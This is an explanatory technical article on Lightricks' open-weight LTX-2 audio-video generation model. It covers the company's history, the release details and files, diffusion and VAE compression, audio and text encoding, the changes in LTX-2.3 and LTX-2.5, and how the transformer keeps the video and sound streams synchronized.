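# LTX-2, the open-weight model from Lightricks that generates video and sound together

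## What Lightricks released, and the background needed to follow it

LTX-2 is a generative AI model from the Israeli software company Lightricks that makes short video clips with sound. It takes a text description, and optionally a still image to start from, and produces up to 20 seconds of video with matching speech, music and background noise. In January 2026 Lightricks published the model's weights, the 19 billion numbers set during training, so that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. Its best-known rivals, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3, could be used only through their makers' own services.

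Zeev Farbman and four co-founders started Lightricks in 2013, and the Jerusalem company became known for Facetune, a photo-editing app that still funds its AI work. Calcalist's *Lightricks to split into two companies as it cuts another 75 jobs*, from June 2026, reports that the app had revenue of around $300 million and net profit of about $100 million, and that Farbman said the company had invested about $150 million in AI so far. Globes' *Lightricks spinoff uses video to train robots*, from August 2026, reports that the two businesses were expected to separate at the end of 2026, subject to approval by the Israel Tax Authority, with Farbman heading the AI company, LTX.

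Farbman has offered two reasons for giving away such an expensive model. At the release he objected to closed APIs, which let customers send requests to a model without holding a copy. The Decoder's *Lightricks open-sources AI video model LTX-2, challenges Sora and Veo* quotes him as saying, "What concerns me is that someone else will own my augmentation." He also told Globes about a commercial plan, in which small firms build on the model for free and negotiate a licence once their revenue passes $10 million.

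### From LTX-Video to LTX-2

The LTX line began in November 2024 with LTX-Video, a model of just under 2 billion parameters (another word for weights) that made silent clips. Its selling point was speed. HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues (2025) reported in *LTX-Video* that it produced five seconds of video at 768 × 512 pixels in two seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor.

A version with 13 billion parameters, LTXV-13B, followed on 6 May 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks shakes up AI video creation with powerful open-source model* (2025) described it that day as a large step up in picture quality. Lightricks' press release, *LTX Video Model Trained on 13 Billion Parameters Launched*, describes multiscale rendering, a new method in which the model first drafts the clip in low detail to settle the coarse motion, then adds structure and lighting in later passes. LTX-2 still works in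 a similar way. The 13-billion-parameter line also reached clips of 60 seconds, three times as long as LTX-2 offers, though without sound.

Lightricks announced LTX-2 on 23 October 2025. Clips then ran up to 10 seconds, and the model was available through the company's platform, partner sites and an API that it was opening gradually. Lightricks (2025) promised to release the weights "later this fall", and SiliconANGLE, in *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025), expected them the next month. Johnson's *Introducing LTX-2*, on the company's blog, gives two dates for the release, late November 2025 in one paragraph and January 2026 in another. Someone probably corrected one date after the schedule slipped and overlooked the other.

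The release did come in January 2026, though the documents differ on the exact day. Lightricks' *LTX-2 Community License Agreement* (2026) is dated 5 January, while the public announcement and the technical paper came out on 6 January. Introl's *LTX-2*, a vendor's blog post, also gives 6 January as the release day. By then the maximum clip length had doubled to 20 seconds.

Lightricks has since released two more versions. LTX-2.3, from March 2026, raised the parameter count to 22 billion. LTX-2.5, from August 2026, can generate several connected shots in one pass. The *LTX-2.5* model card also lists a new text encoder and a new decoder that turns the model's internal data back into pictures.

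### What anyone could download

Lightricks' *LTX-2 Model Card* lists seven files.

| File | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| ltx-2-19b-dev | The full model at 16 bits per weight (BF16), suitable for further training |
| ltx-2-19b-dev-fp8 | The full model at 8 bits per weight |
| ltx-2-19b-dev-fp4 | The full model in NVFP4, an NVIDIA format of about 4 bits per weight |
| ltx-2-19b-distilled | A distilled model that needs only 8 denoising steps |
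| ltx-2-19b-distilled-lora-384 | The same speed-up as an add-on to the full model |
| ltx-2-spatial-upscaler-x2-1.0 | An upscaler for higher resolution |
| ltx-2-temporal-upscaler-x2-1.0 | An upscaler for more frames per second |

A user needs only one of the first four files to generate a clip. The formats with fewer bits save memory. A distilled model is trained to reach a similar result in far fewer steps. A LoRA, the format of the fifth file, is a small set of added weights that adapts a large model without retraining all of it. The upscalers are small separate networks that process a clip after the main model has generated a draft.

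The "19b" in the file names stands for 19 billion parameters. The technical paper *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the split as 14 billion for video and 5 billion for audio in its abstract, but 13 billion and 3 billion in its conclusion, which does not add up to 19 billion. The abstract's figures are the better ones to use because they match the files.

The code comes in three packages. The first, ltx-core, defines the network and loads the weights. Lightricks' *LTX-Core* page describes it as the foundation for the other two. The second, ltx-pipelines, combines the parts to perform tasks such as text-to-video or image-to-video, and most people who run the model from Python will start there. The third, ltx-trainer, lets users adapt the model to their own material. Lightricks also provides several LoRAs, including a set for camera movements, and support for ComfyUI, a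 free program in which users build a workflow by connecting blocks on screen.

The package omits the language model LTX-2 uses to read prompts and the data used to train LTX-2. The language model is Google's Gemma 3, which users must download separately, according to the instructions in Lightricks' code repository, *LTX-2*. In October, Lightricks had named "datasets" among the components already on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and SiliconANGLE reported that training datasets would be released with the weights. But neither Johnson's *LTX-2 Is Now Open Source* nor the contents list in GamesBeat's *Lightricks open sources LTX-2 AI audio and video generation model* includes any datasets, and Lightricks' *LTX-2 Open Weights License 0.X* (2026) expressly excludes the training data. Outsiders can therefore run LTX-2 and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

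### How noise becomes a clip

LTX-2 is a diffusion model, so it generates a clip by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. To train the network, engineers take a real clip, say of a dog running along a beach, mix in a known amount of noise, and have the network estimate the difference between the noisy version and the clean one. They repeat this with an enormous number of clips, at every noise level from light grain to complete static. The trained network can then start with pure static and the words "a dog running along a beach" and produce a clip of a dog that appears in none of the training clips.

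The mixing follows a simple formula, which HaCohen and colleagues give in the LTX-Video paper. Let z₀ be one number from the clean clip, ε a random number, and t the noise level, from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The noisy value is then

z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε

Suppose the clean value is 0.8 and the random one is −0.4. At t = 1 the mixture is −0.4, at t = 0.5 it is 0.2, and at t = 0 it is 0.8, so the values lie on a straight line. Flow matching trains the network to predict the velocity, which is the change from noise to data along that line, here 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Training compares the network's prediction with the true velocity and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Generation starts from the noise and repeatedly adds the velocity multiplied by the step size. Four steps of 0.25 each add 0.3, moving the value from −0.4 through −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.8.

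Diffusion models need many steps because the network can't always predict the right velocity. If it could, one step would be enough. At the start, its input is pure noise, and countless different clips would fit the prompt. The best first estimate is roughly an average of them all, which is a blur. A short step in that direction rules some clips out, so the next estimate is sharper, and the process repeats. A distilled version that needs only eight steps is therefore useful.

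The numbers in these formulas are latents, a compressed form of a clip's pixels. The five-second LTX-Video clip mentioned above has 121 frames of 768 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or about 143 million numbers, and denoising that many repeatedly would be very slow. A pair of networks called a VAE (variational autoencoder) therefore compresses the clip into latents and rebuilds the picture at the end. This is roughly like saving a photograph as a JPEG, except that the format is learned in training rather than designed by an engineer. LTX-Video's VAE turns the example clip into about 786,000 numbers, some 180 times fewer. LTX-2 builds on the same kind of latent space for its pictures and has a second VAE for sound.

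The network handles latents in units called tokens. In LTX-Video, one token covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels over eight frames, such as a patch of the dog's fur for a third of a second. The example clip comes to 6,144 tokens, each with 128 numbers. An audio token in LTX-2 covers about a twenty-fifth of a second, so five seconds of barking and surf need only about 126 tokens. The prompt also becomes tokens, each a word or part of a word.

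A transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, does the denoising. A transformer that removes noise from latent tokens is called a diffusion transformer, or DiT, a design that William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced. It has many layers, and its central operation is attention, which passes information between tokens. For every token, a layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. For example, a token that covers the dog's front paw might get 60 percent of its new information from tokens that cover the same paw a moment earlier, 30 percent from the wet sand below and 10 percent from everything else (these figures are invented). This helps the paw continue its movement and leave its print in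 the right place. When tokens of one kind take information from tokens of another, as when the video tokens for the paw use the word "dog" in the prompt, the operation is called cross-attention.

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with every other. With 6,144 tokens, each layer has about 38 million pairs, and doubling the tokens would quadruple the pairs. HaCohen and colleagues note in the LTX-Video paper that other video models of the time packed 1,024 or 2,048 pixels into a token, while theirs packs 8,192. Compared with a model that packs 2,048, LTX-Video has a quarter of the tokens and a sixteenth of the pairs for the same video. The researchers call this compression the main source of the model's speed. However, such small latents have trouble holding fine detail, so the decoder has to generate some of it when it rebuilds the picture.

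### Sound and picture together, or one after the other

LTX-2 uses joint generation, in which a single process denoises video and sound together and each can influence the other before either is finished. The alternative is a cascade, in which one model produces one medium, usually silent video, and a second model adds the other.

HaCohen and colleagues argue for generating video and sound together because each affects the other. Lip movement follows the sound, while echoes and impact noises follow the picture. Suppose an actor in a stone cellar says "close the door" and then slams it. If the video is generated first, the lips move before there is any speech, and the audio model must fit the words to those movements. If the sound is generated first, the audio model must settle how the voice echoes and when the door slams before there is a cellar or a door. In a joint process, the mouth and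 the speech take shape at the same time and can adjust to each other at every step.

As an account of where cascades go wrong, this is convincing. The authors also put it more strongly, writing that such systems "fail to model the full joint distribution", that is, the probabilities of all the possible pairings of picture and sound. That is too strong as a matter of principle. Any joint distribution splits exactly into two stages:

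p(video, sound) = p(video) · p(sound | video)

Generating video first and a soundtrack second would lose nothing if both models were perfect, but a real video model trained only on silent footage has had little training signal for matching mouth movements to a particular sentence. Once its video is fixed, the second stage cannot change the lip movements.

The paper reports no experiment that would settle how much this hurts results in practice. The rivals it names in its audiovisual comparison, Ovi, Veo 3 and Sora 2, all generate sound with their video, so none is a cascade. A fair test would compare LTX-2 with a good silent video model plus a good soundtrack model on the same prompts. It would score dialogue scenes and impact noises separately, because the argument implies a different failure depending on whether the video or the sound is generated first.

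Generating video and sound in sequence is still useful when one of them already exists. A film-maker may have footage that needs sound, or a recorded voice that needs video of someone speaking. LTX-2 can do both because it keeps video and audio in separate latents and can hold one fixed while it generates the other. The Lightricks repository includes a ready pipeline for generating video to fit an existing audio file.

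### Who had joint models before

Closed models from Google and OpenAI generated video and sound together before LTX-2. Google DeepMind's Veo 3 did so earlier in 2025, and HaCohen and colleagues credit it with showing the potential of the approach. OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, the month before Lightricks announced LTX-2, and Google released Veo 3.1 a week before that announcement.

There were open models as well. The chatbot company Character.AI published the paper on Ovi in October 2025, three months before LTX-2's weights came out. Ovi joins two equal networks of 5 billion parameters, one for video and one for sound, both adapted from a smaller version of Wan 2.2, Alibaba's silent video model. HaCohen and colleagues list Ovi as open source, along with BridgeDiT, another joint system from the same month. They criticize both models for duplicating an existing network for the second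 medium, which takes a lot of computation, but do not dispute that the models generate video and sound jointly.

Ovi contradicts the broadest claims about LTX-2, which came from Introl and GamesBeat. The title of Introl's post presents LTX-2 as the first open-source model to generate synchronized video and audio, and GamesBeat wrote that an open model was supporting both natively "for the first time". In October, before the weights were public, Lightricks had called LTX-2 "the first complete open-source AI video foundation model".

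Farbman made a more careful claim in January, telling GamesBeat that LTX-2 was "the first truly open audio-video model". He tied this to open weights, training code and a design for consumer graphics cards. The claim may well hold under those conditions, though it depends heavily on what "truly" means. Johnson makes the more easily checked claim that no earlier open-weight model offered up to 20 seconds of synchronized sound and picture at 4K resolution and 50 frames per second. HaCohen and colleagues put Ovi's limit at 10 seconds, which supports the claim at least on length.

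## How video, sound and text are encoded and decoded

The networks that encode video, sound and text, and those that decode the finished clip, limit how much detail the clip can contain, such as the weave of a sweater or the high frequencies of a cymbal crash.

An example clip has 121 frames at 1280 × 704 pixels and lasts about five seconds at 24 frames per second. Its prompt describes a ferry steward who says "mind the step" in a strong Scottish accent while spray hits the deck.

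### Video

The video VAE comes from LTX-Video, and the LTX-2 paper adds little about it. In the code Lightricks published for LTX-2, each token still represents a block of 32 × 32 pixels over eight frames with 128 numbers, a compression of 192 to 1.

Other video models of late 2024 built their tokens in two stages. HunyuanVideo's VAE turned each block of 8 × 8 pixels over four frames into a latent of 16 numbers, and the transformer's input layer then joined four neighbouring latents into one token. Joining only puts the numbers side by side, so if two neighbours contain nearly the same information, the token contains it twice. LTX-Video does all the compression in the VAE, where training can remove this repetition. HaCohen and colleagues checked this by analysing the latents of 128 videos. Many of the 128 channels were correlated early in training, but by the end the correlations were close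 to zero.

Newer models have also moved towards compressing video in larger blocks. *KVAE-3.0* (2026), a paper on video compression, lists HunyuanVideo-1.5, the 5-billion-parameter Wan2.2 and MiniMax-H3 as using one latent for each block of 16 × 16 pixels over four frames. That block is an eighth the size of LTX-2's, though a model can still group these latents into larger tokens afterwards.

The encoder is causal, which means that the latents for any moment depend only on the current and earlier frames. The first frame has nothing before it, so the encoder gives it a latent frame of its own. Each later latent frame covers eight video frames. A clip of F frames therefore has

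F′ = 1 + (F − 1) / 8

latent frames. For the ferry clip that is 1 + 120/8 = 16. Each latent frame is 1280/32 = 40 tokens wide and 704/32 = 22 tokens high, so the video comes to 40 × 22 × 16 = 14,080 tokens. HunyuanVideo's original scheme would need 80 × 44 × 31 = 109,120 for the same clip.

The same arithmetic explains why width and height must be multiples of 32, and why the number of frames must be a multiple of 8 plus 1, such as 113, 121 or 129. At 24 frames per second, clip length can therefore change only in steps of a third of a second. The usual HD height of 720 pixels is not a multiple of 32, so LTX settings often use 704 instead. For other sizes, Lightricks recommends padding the input and cropping the result. For example, a user who needs exactly 720 lines can generate 736 and crop 16. Workflows that start at half size and upscale later need a final width and height that are multiples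 of 64, because the half-size dimensions must also be multiples of 32.

HaCohen and colleagues tested causal and non-causal VAEs and found that the non-causal ones were easier to train to a good reconstruction. They still chose a causal VAE because it treats a still image as a one-frame video, which makes it easier to train on images along with video and to start a clip from a picture.

The encoder also compresses the first frame less than the others. Each 32 × 32 square in that frame holds 3,072 colour values, which the encoder reduces to 128 numbers, a ratio of only 24 to 1. A starting image should therefore keep more detail than a frame from the middle of the clip. Pinning an image to a later point raises a different problem, because one latent frame there represents eight video frames. Hugging Face's documentation for Diffusers, a code library for running such models, warns that those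 eight frames tend to stand still.

#### Getting the detail back

The decoder must generate any detail that the 128 numbers cannot hold, and Lightricks changed the decoder's training for this reason. The simplest training signal is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, but at high compression this favours blur. If the latents do not specify where each hair in the steward's beard lies, a smooth brown patch scores better on average than sharp hairs in slightly wrong places.

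VAE designers therefore usually add a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real pictures from rebuilt ones, and train the decoder to produce pictures that the discriminator misclassifies. An ordinary discriminator receives one picture at a time, which may not be enough to tell whether a soft patch behind the steward is a compression fault or background that the camera left out of focus. LTX-Video's version, the reconstruction GAN, shows the discriminator the original and the rebuilt picture together and trains it to pick the original, so softness counts against the decoder only where the original is sharp. The researchers also added a loss that directly compares fine detail across space and time. They published no scores for the reconstruction GAN, only an example frame with fast motion that looks cleaner than the same frame from a standard GAN.

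The other change was to have the decoder do the last denoising step. In an ordinary latent diffusion model, the transformer is meant to remove all the noise, and the decoder only converts the latents to pixels. In practice the transformer never removes the noise perfectly, and small errors in heavily compressed latents cause visible faults in the pixels. HaCohen and colleagues therefore trained the decoder on latents with noise levels between 0 and 0.2, so that it learned to turn slightly noisy latents directly into clean pixels. In an internal study, viewers strongly preferred clips decoded at noise level 0.05 to clips for which the decoder did no denoising, especially in scenes with a lot of motion. The paper does not report how many viewers took part or how large the margin was.

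It is less clear how much LTX-2 benefits from this method. The LTX-2 paper does not mention it, and the Diffusers library sets the noise level for decoding to 0 by default, so the decoder probably does no denoising when people run LTX-2 there with the default settings.

Some outside evidence suggests that the basic compression works. *TurboVSR* (2025), a paper on video upscaling, reconstructed the same clips with LTX-Video's VAE and with the VAE of Stable Diffusion 3, an image model whose tokens each cover 1/32 as many pixels. It concluded that LTX-Video's VAE restores enough detail for upscaling. This conclusion is based on looking at examples and does not show that the two VAEs are equally good.

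### Sound

LTX-2's audio encoder takes stereo sound at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second for each of the two channels. The ferry clip has about 161,000 of these measurements. Raw measurements are hard for a network to use because the same vowel produces a different series of numbers depending on where in the wave the recording starts.

The first step is to turn each channel into a mel spectrogram. A computer cuts the sound into short slices and measures the energy in each frequency band of each slice. The result is a kind of picture, with time along one side and frequency along the other. In the word "step", the "s" is a bright smudge near the top, the "t" is a short gap and a click, and the vowel is a stack of stripes lower down. "Mel" refers to the spacing of the bands, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. This is much like human hearing, since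 most people can easily tell 200 Hz from 300 Hz but would struggle to tell 7,200 Hz from 7,300 Hz.

A causal VAE then compresses the two spectrograms together, much as the video VAE compresses the colour channels of a picture. According to Lightricks, it merges every four columns into one and reduces the frequency axis to 16 rows of eight numbers each, or 128 numbers per time step. Each step is one token and lasts about a twenty-fifth of a second. An audio token covers all the frequencies, so the tokens form a sequence in time, whereas the video tokens form a three-dimensional grid.

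The ferry clip lasts 121/24 = 5.04 seconds and has about 126 audio tokens and 14,080 video tokens, a ratio of roughly 1 to 112. A 20-second clip with the same frame size has 481 frames, about 501 audio tokens and 53,680 video tokens. This imbalance is why the two halves of the transformer are unequal. Sound is still compressed less than video, with each audio token replacing 1,280 measurements with 128 numbers, a ratio of 10 to 1.

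To decode sound, the VAE's decoder rebuilds the spectrograms, and a second network, the vocoder, turns them into a waveform. The second step is difficult because a spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but not where its wave is in its cycle. Many waveforms therefore fit the same spectrogram, and the wrong choice sounds metallic or hollow. LTX-2's vocoder is a modified HiFi-GAN, a 2020 design that is also trained with discriminators. HaCohen and colleagues doubled the network's internal channels so that it could produce the left and right audio channels together, and trained it to output audio at 24 kHz.

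#### What 16 kHz leaves out

A digital recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, the limit is 8 kHz, while young people with good hearing can hear up to about 20 kHz. NVIDIA's *Achieving State-of-the-Art Zero-Shot Waveform Audio Generation across Audio Types*, a post about another vocoder, gives 44 kHz as a rate that covers the whole audible range. Aalto University's *Bandwidth extension (BWE)*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes sound without its high frequencies as dull and darker than the original.

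Speech stays intelligible without frequencies above 8 kHz, so listeners would still understand the steward, but they would lose part of the hiss in "step" and much of the spray's brightness. Music with cymbals or brushed drums would lose more.

LTX-2 outputs audio at 24 kHz, which can carry frequencies up to 12 kHz, but the spectrogram contains nothing above 8 kHz. The vocoder therefore generates the band between 8 and 12 kHz from patterns it learned in training. This can sound natural in a generated clip. If a user passes a real recording through the VAE and back, however, everything above 8 kHz in the result comes from the vocoder, not the original recording.

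Lightricks warns that audio without speech may be of lower quality, but gives no reason. The 16 kHz limit may contribute, since it would affect music and sound effects more than speech, but a shortage of good training clips without speech would have the same effect.

### Text

LTX-Video encoded its prompts with T5-XXL, an older text encoder from Google. LTX-2 uses the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a language model built for chat. LTX-2 takes the numbers Gemma computes internally while processing the prompt, rather than a written reply. Lightricks kept Gemma's weights frozen and trained only the parts that come after it.

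Gemma processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a new list of 3,840 numbers for every text token. Many image and video models use only the list from the last layer, whose main purpose is to predict the next word. LTX-2 uses the lists from all the layers, because earlier research on image generators found that the last layer alone gives worse results. According to HaCohen and colleagues, the early layers hold information close to the sound and form of words, and the later ones hold meaning.

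The feature extractor combines the layers in three steps.

1. It centres and rescales the numbers from each layer, so that a layer with large values does not drown out the rest.
2. It joins the lists for each token end to end. A settings file from Lightricks gives the number of lists as 49, which fits Gemma's 48 layers plus the initial word vectors. Each token now has 49 × 3,840 = 188,160 numbers.
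3. It multiplies this long list by a matrix, W, to get back to 3,840 numbers.

W has 188,160 × 3,840 entries, or about 720 million, over a third of the number of parameters in the whole first LTX-Video model. Lightricks trained W together with the rest of LTX-2 for a brief initial stage, using the ordinary denoising loss, and then froze W.

#### Connectors and thinking tokens

Another weakness of Gemma for this job is that, like other chat models, it uses causal attention, so each text token can take information only from the tokens before it. If the steward says "wind the rope", the words after "wind" determine whether it rhymes with "find" or with "pinned", but the token for "wind" contains nothing about them. Similarly, if the prompt mentions the accent after the line of dialogue, the tokens for that line contain nothing about the accent. Later tokens can draw on the earlier ones, so the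 information is still available, but the network has to combine it from several tokens.

LTX-2 therefore passes the text through a connector, a small transformer with bidirectional attention, so every token can draw on every other. The video and audio streams each have their own two-layer connector. Both connectors start from the same features but produce different versions of the prompt, with 4,096 numbers per token for video and 2,048 for audio. The video connector can specialize in the steward's uniform and the light on the deck, and the audio connector in the words and the voice.

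The connectors also add what the paper calls thinking tokens and Lightricks' code calls "registers". Prompts differ in length, and software normally fills the unused positions with empty padding. LTX-2 fills them with vectors that it learned in training, 128 for each stream. These start out the same for every prompt, and in the connector they collect information from the whole text, for example that the scene is outdoors, windy and tense. The tokens pass through two layers once and produce no text, unlike the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out before answering.

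All this probably helps with speech. A silent video model can do well with a rough representation of the prompt, because many different pictures fit "a steward on a ferry". But for a spoken line, the audio stream has to produce particular sounds in a particular order, so it needs the exact words, their pronunciation and the manner of speaking.

The paper offers little evidence of how much each part contributes. HaCohen and colleagues write that their approach led to "significantly improved phonetic accuracy", but they report no ablation, the standard experiment in which researchers remove one part and measure how much worse the results get. They could, for instance, have trained versions with only Gemma's last layer, or without the thinking tokens, and counted the wrong words in the resulting speech. Most of the benefit may come from Gemma itself, or from the detailed transcripts in the training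 captions.

LTX-2 uses a multilingual language model, but according to its paper, its pronunciation is worse in languages and dialects that were rare in the training data. The metadata on the Lightricks model card lists nine languages, including Japanese, Korean and Chinese, while the card's text lists only English.

### What LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 replaced

Within eight months of the release Lightricks had changed almost every part described above.

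| Part | LTX-2 | LTX-2.3 | LTX-2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video VAE | LTX-Video design | Rebuilt, with a new latent space | Convolutional VAE for encoding |
| Video decoder | Part of the VAE | Part of the rebuilt VAE | Convolutional or diffusion decoder |
| Sound output | 24 kHz | 48 kHz | 48 kHz |
| Text encoder | Gemma 3 12B, frozen | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 12B, fine-tuned |
| Text connectors | Two layers per stream | About four times larger | No change announced |

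#### LTX-2.3: soft textures and stray noises

Lightricks rebuilt the VAE for LTX-2.3 to reduce blur, changing its architecture and training it on better data. Farbman admitted in *LTX-2.3 and LTX Desktop* that hair and edges had come out softer than the company wanted, especially at low resolutions. The block size appears unchanged, since Hugging Face's *LTX-2.3 (Diffusers)* lists the same rules for dimensions and frame counts as before.

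The new VAE may have introduced a fault of its own. *VAE produces grid-like tile artifacts on flat regions*, a bug report from developers who were fine-tuning it for another purpose, describes a regular grid in the decoded picture. The grid is most visible on plain backgrounds, so it would probably show in a clear sky over the ferry.

Farbman said the sound had random noises and sudden dropouts. Lightricks removed clips with silence, noise and recording faults from the training data and replaced the vocoder. According to a settings file in a copy of LTX-2.3 published by the Hugging Face user OzzyGT, the new vocoder uses one network to rebuild a waveform at 16 kHz and a second to raise it to 48 kHz. The Aalto textbook describes this technique, called bandwidth extension, for recordings that lack high frequencies. A rate of 48 kHz covers the whole range of human hearing, so the output no longer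 has to sound dull. But the second network has to generate everything above 8 kHz, because a 16 kHz waveform can't contain higher frequencies.

LTX advertised the new sound as having a third as many artifacts as before, without explaining how it counted them. In the same announcement, it claimed "4X better prompt understanding", but that figure refers to the size of the text connector and doesn't measure how often the model gets a prompt right. A larger connector may well help the model follow complicated prompts more closely, and Farbman says it does for scenes with several subjects or particular spatial arrangements.

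#### LTX-2.5: a decoder that is itself a diffusion model

A decoder is fairly easy to replace as long as the new one accepts the same latents. The company Pruna AI made a replacement for LTX-2.3 that works with the existing encoder and transformer. ComfyUI Wiki's *PrunaVAED* (2026) reports that the new decoder turns the latents of a five-second 720p clip into pixels in 0.50 seconds on an H100, compared with 0.84 seconds for the original.

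In LTX-2.5, Lightricks used the same freedom to improve quality instead. The new decoder starts with random pixel noise and removes it, guided by the latents. LTX-Video's decoder did only the last part of the denoising, in a single pass. According to ComfyUI's launch post, the new decoder was meant to fix faults such as unclear faces, illegible lettering and smears in fast motion. In all these cases, heavy compression leaves too little information, and an ordinary decoder tends to produce an average.

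The new decoder draws its own noise, so the same latents can give slightly different pictures each time unless the user fixes the random seed. It is also slower and needs more memory, so Lightricks supplies a conventional decoder as well. Diffusers uses the conventional decoder by default, so anyone who follows the library's basic example gets LTX-2.5 without the new one.

Lightricks also announced "diffusion fidelity rendering", which is meant to make the fixed compression rate more flexible. As ComfyUI explains it, the model generates motion and composition in latents that are compressed eightfold in time, as before, and adds high-quality keyframes, with more for complicated scenes and fewer for simple ones. A final stage renders the pixels from the latents and keyframes. The spray on the ferry deck would get more computation than the empty sky, whereas LTX-2 gives every block the same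 128 numbers whatever it shows.

The latents seem to have changed little, if at all, between LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5. Lightricks tells users to keep using the LTX-2.3 upscalers, which work directly on latents. In *M5 VAE Errors*, a Hugging Face discussion, a Mac user who could not run the new VAEs reports that the LTX-2.3 ones worked in their place.

Lightricks changed the text encoder in LTX-2.5 because, it says, earlier versions dropped details from long prompts with several characters, camera moves and actions. LTX-2 used a frozen, general-purpose language model, while LTX-2.5 uses a version of Gemma 4 that the company fine-tuned for the task. The text encoder in LTX-2 and LTX-2.3 could also do prompt enhancement, which means expanding a short prompt into a detailed one. The fine-tuned Gemma 4 cannot, so users need a second, smaller Gemma model for it. Many will want one, because LTX-2.5 learned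 from long captions and does worse with short prompts, according to Lightricks' *LTX 2.5 Diffusers*.

LTX-2.5 also has a small network that uses the connectors' output to estimate how long the described shot should last. It rounds the estimate to a permitted frame count (a multiple of 8, plus 1), so users who don't set a length no longer have to work out a valid one.

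## How the video and audio streams stay synchronized

LTX-2 synchronizes video and audio as it generates them, without a separate component to align them afterward. Its transformer denoises video tokens and audio tokens in two parallel streams, which exchange information in each of its 48 layers, called blocks. These exchanges repeat at every denoising step, so a clip that takes eight steps involves at least 384 in each direction.

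In the stone cellar example, the actor says "close the door" and then slams the door exactly two seconds into the clip. Like the ferry clip, this one has 121 frames at 24 frames per second, with 14,080 video tokens and 126 audio tokens.

### Inside one block

Lightricks lists four operations, which every block carries out in this order:

1. **Self-attention.** Video tokens take information from other video tokens, and audio tokens from other audio tokens. This helps the door keep its shape as it swings, and helps the echo match the slam that caused it.
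2. **Text cross-attention.** Video tokens take information from the video version of the prompt and audio tokens from the audio version. The words "slams the door" therefore reach both streams.
3. **Audio-video cross-attention.** Video tokens take information from audio tokens, and audio tokens from video tokens.
4. **Feed-forward layer.** A small network processes each token separately. It can combine what the token has gathered, such as heavy wood, fast movement and stone walls, into the features of a loud bang with a long echo.

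The block adds each result to the numbers a token already has, so the token keeps its own content when it takes in information from the other stream. Between operations, RMS normalization rescales each token's numbers to a similar overall size, because they could otherwise grow out of control over 48 blocks.

Inside the transformer, a video token has 4,096 numbers and an audio token has 2,048, so the third operation cannot compare them directly. Learned matrices convert both into queries, keys and values of a common size, which is 2,048 numbers in the released settings. The block splits these into 32 groups of 64, called heads, and each head computes its own attention weights. One head might specialize in mouths and speech while another responds to impacts.

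The exchange between video and audio requires few comparisons. Self-attention among the video tokens compares 14,080 × 14,080 pairs, or about 198 million. Attention between video and audio compares 14,080 × 126 pairs in each direction, or about 1.8 million, less than one percent as many.

### Positions in time and space

Attention by itself compares tokens by content and ignores their order, so a bang would match a door that closes at second 2 and one that closes at second 4 equally well. LTX-2 adds position information with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a method that most current transformers use.

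RoPE groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. For one pair, the match between a query at time t₁ and a key at time t₂ is

match = |q| · |k| · cos(φ + ω · (t₁ − t₂))

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the arrows, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and ω is the speed of rotation. The match depends on the difference between the two times, not on the times themselves.

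Suppose both arrows have length 1 and start in the same direction, and ω is 90 degrees per second. An audio token at second 2 then has a match of 1 with a video token at second 2, 0 with one at second 3, and −1 with one at second 4. In a longer clip, the match would return to 1 at second 6, so this pair alone couldn't distinguish second 6 from second 2. RoPE avoids this problem by using many pairs that turn at different speeds, like the hands of a clock. The slow pairs separate the start of the clip from the end, and the fast ones separate neighbouring moments.

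LTX-2 uses rotary position embeddings (RoPE) to encode position in both streams. In the video stream, they cover width, height and time, so self-attention can take into account how far apart two parts of the video are, both within the frame and in time. In the audio stream, they cover only time. When the streams exchange information, LTX-2 uses only the time axis for both, so it relates sounds to images by when they occur.

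Video tokens drop their rotation for width and height when they are matched with audio tokens, because an audio token has no position in the picture. It contains all the frequencies and both stereo channels of one moment. If the video tokens kept that rotation, the audio tokens would need invented coordinates, such as the centre of the frame. The match between a bang and a door would then depend partly on the door's distance from the centre, which has nothing to do with whether the door made the noise.

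As a result, all 880 video tokens in one latent frame have the same position when the block compares them with audio, so only their content distinguishes them. Two faces in the same frame, for example, differ only in details such as which mouth is opening. This may contribute to a weakness that HaCohen and colleagues report in scenes with several speakers, where the model sometimes gives a line to the wrong character. Similarly, the stereo balance can reflect that a door is on the left only if the door's video tokens encode its location. The paper reports no test of whether sounds come from the correct side.

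The released settings limit positions to 20 on the time axis of both streams and to 2,048 on the height and width axes, evidently in seconds and pixels. Because both streams use seconds for time, their different numbers of tokens per second do not matter. The limit of 20 matches the longest clip LTX-2 officially supports. HaCohen and colleagues warn that synchronization can get worse beyond roughly 20 seconds.

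The same researchers describe using only time as "enforcing" a focus on synchronization, which overstates the effect. RoPE makes the time difference available to the network, but any audio token can still take information from any video token in the clip. This is useful because thunder can follow lightning by several seconds, and footsteps can start before a person walks into view.

### Gates that depend on the noise level

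At the start of generation both streams contain only noise, so neither has much to offer the other. LTX-2 adjusts the exchange to the noise level with AdaLN, short for adaptive layer normalization. A small network converts the noise level into a list of scales and a list of shifts, and the block applies them to a token's numbers:

x′ = x · (1 + scale) + shift

The block uses one set of scales and shifts for tokens that receive information (the queries) and another for tokens that supply it (the keys and values). After the attention step it multiplies the result by a gate, a further list of numbers, before adding it to the token:

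video ← video + gate(audio noise level) · information from audio

audio ← audio + gate(video noise level) · information from video

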